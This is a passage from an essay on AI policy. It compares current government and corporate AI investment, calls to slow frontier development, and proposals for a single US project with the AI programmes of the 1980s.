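| Japan, aid for domestic AI | Fiscal 2026 | About 1.9 | Planned |
| US, AI and quantum office | Fiscal 2027 | 1.2 | Requested |

The four companies together spent about $355 billion. Some of this went on warehouses and offices, and much of the computing power they bought serves ordinary cloud customers. Even if only a third was for AI, that third would be about 100 times the American request. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their computing power, so much of the spending on their behalf appears in the accounts of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

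The American table entry also leaves out defence and intelligence spending on AI, part of which is secret. The table has no entry for China. Prabhakar and colleagues give private AI investment in 2024 as $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. This ratio of about twelve to one can't be applied to total spending, because state-backed money matters much more in China and no complete count of it exists.

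The American request was about 0.3 percent of the four companies' capital spending. The Fifth Generation project's peak budget was also about 0.3 percent of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research. But in 1990 Japanese companies were spending most of that money outside the project's field, while American companies are now building the technology that governments want to lead in.

### Who sets the pace

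Companies decide when to release new models, mostly by watching their competitors. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected in September 2024 that the next generation would consist of Claude 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2 from Google DeepMind, GPT-5 from OpenAI and Llama 4 from Meta. All four companies released these models between December 2024 and August 2025. No government had set them a timetable, and American policy changed direction during this period, when Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025.

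After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a single day. Investors had known about China's national AI plan for more than seven years, but they changed their expectations when they saw a working model that seemed to need fewer chips.

State plans have mostly followed private work or helped to pay for it. Genesis buys and adapts what companies develop, and Japan and South Korea are paying their own firms to catch up with foreign ones. China's 2017 plan came earlier and probably helped by telling local officials, banks and universities that AI was a priority, but Chinese companies chose which models to build. Governments have affected the pace of development more directly by controlling supplies, since American chip restrictions limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

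### Calls for a slower pace

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. If a company could slow down without falling behind its competitors, its employees would not need a government to arrange it. The letter is therefore good evidence that they feel race pressure, though it does not measure how strong that pressure is.

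Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law for the most advanced developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

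David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that rules meant to control an industry end up serving its established firms. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, and its experts would probably help to write the tests. The cost to small firms depends on whether they have to comply, and Belfield argues that rules tied to the amount of computing used in training would affect only a few very large developers. The leading companies would also lose the most from a compulsory wait, because they have the strongest models to deploy.

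The possible loss of ground to foreign rivals is a more serious problem. If Chinese models are three to eight months behind, a wait of two or three months could use up between a quarter and all of the American lead, and developers would have to wait again after the next big advance. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese developers learn partly from American releases and would have less to learn from during a wait. The risk of losing the lead is a strong reason to seek an international arrangement, as the employees did.

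All these proposals rely on the state to reduce race pressure. Governments got little practice at this from the programmes of the 1980s, which were meant to speed up research.

### The case for a single American project

Another way to stop American companies racing each other would be to merge their most advanced work into one project. Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment, which few companies could afford. A joint project could do this training at well-guarded sites and share the benefits among its members. Belfield thinks it would be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by a big technology company or a single state.

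Several companies are already spending on this scale, which weakens the part of this argument that depends on cost. The arguments about security and safety do not depend on companies running out of money. Belfield also recommends starting with a pilot and increasing investment only if it works, which would avoid the early commitment that hurt the Fifth Generation project.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares the risks of the present "light-touch" approach, in which private companies develop AI with little regulation, with those of a national project, in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. Barnett and Scher are much more worried about the national project.

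| Risk | National project | Light-touch approach |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or others misuse AI | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful conditions | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think a central project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. But it could also start an arms race with other countries and give a few people enormous power. It would not make loss of control less likely, because the project would still be racing against foreign rivals. They consider both approaches unacceptably dangerous and want countries to build the means to halt advanced AI development together.

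These ratings are judgements by researchers at an institute that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. The researchers support neither of the two approaches, so their comparison is still useful.

Economic models of research funding suggest another objection, which is that managers with a single funder have less reason to admit that a project is going badly. Barnett and Scher ask how a national project would recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous, and the history of such projects gives little reason to think it would. DARPA's managers changed their goal when machine intelligence proved too hard, but they had another use for the money. The managers of a project that had absorbed all its domestic rivals might have no such alternative, and no competitor at home to show them a better approach.

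### Comparison with the 1980s

Officials still cite foreign threats to win funding, much as they did in the 1980s. Trump's order described a race, as Kahn's first proposal had in 1982, and China's planners pointed to the strategies of developed countries. Garvey's argument that such threats serve the people who want funding applies to officials in both countries, although China is a much closer rival to the United States in AI than Japan was.

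Congress seems to have found the threat less persuasive in 2026 than in 1983. In 1983 it gave DARPA almost all the money requested for the first year. In 2026 both chambers refused the $1.2 billion for the new AI office, and the Senate draft would allow less than half that amount for Genesis work. Legislators may have seen less need for public money when companies were already spending so much.

The biggest difference from the 1980s is that today's AI products work and people pay for them. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the price of a given level of model performance fell by a factor of more than 280 in the two years to late 2024, so many more customers could afford capable AI. In the 1980s the promised machines did not exist, and alarm about them faded as specialists learned how far off they were. Better information does less to calm rivals now, because tests keep showing that the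 rivals are close to one another.

Private capital also makes the race less dependent on governments. When MITI stopped paying for the parallel inference computer, its development largely ended. If Congress ended the Genesis Mission, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would keep competing. Investors can lose patience too, as they did with the makers of Lisp machines, but a fall in private spending would probably depend more on sales and profits than on any state plan.
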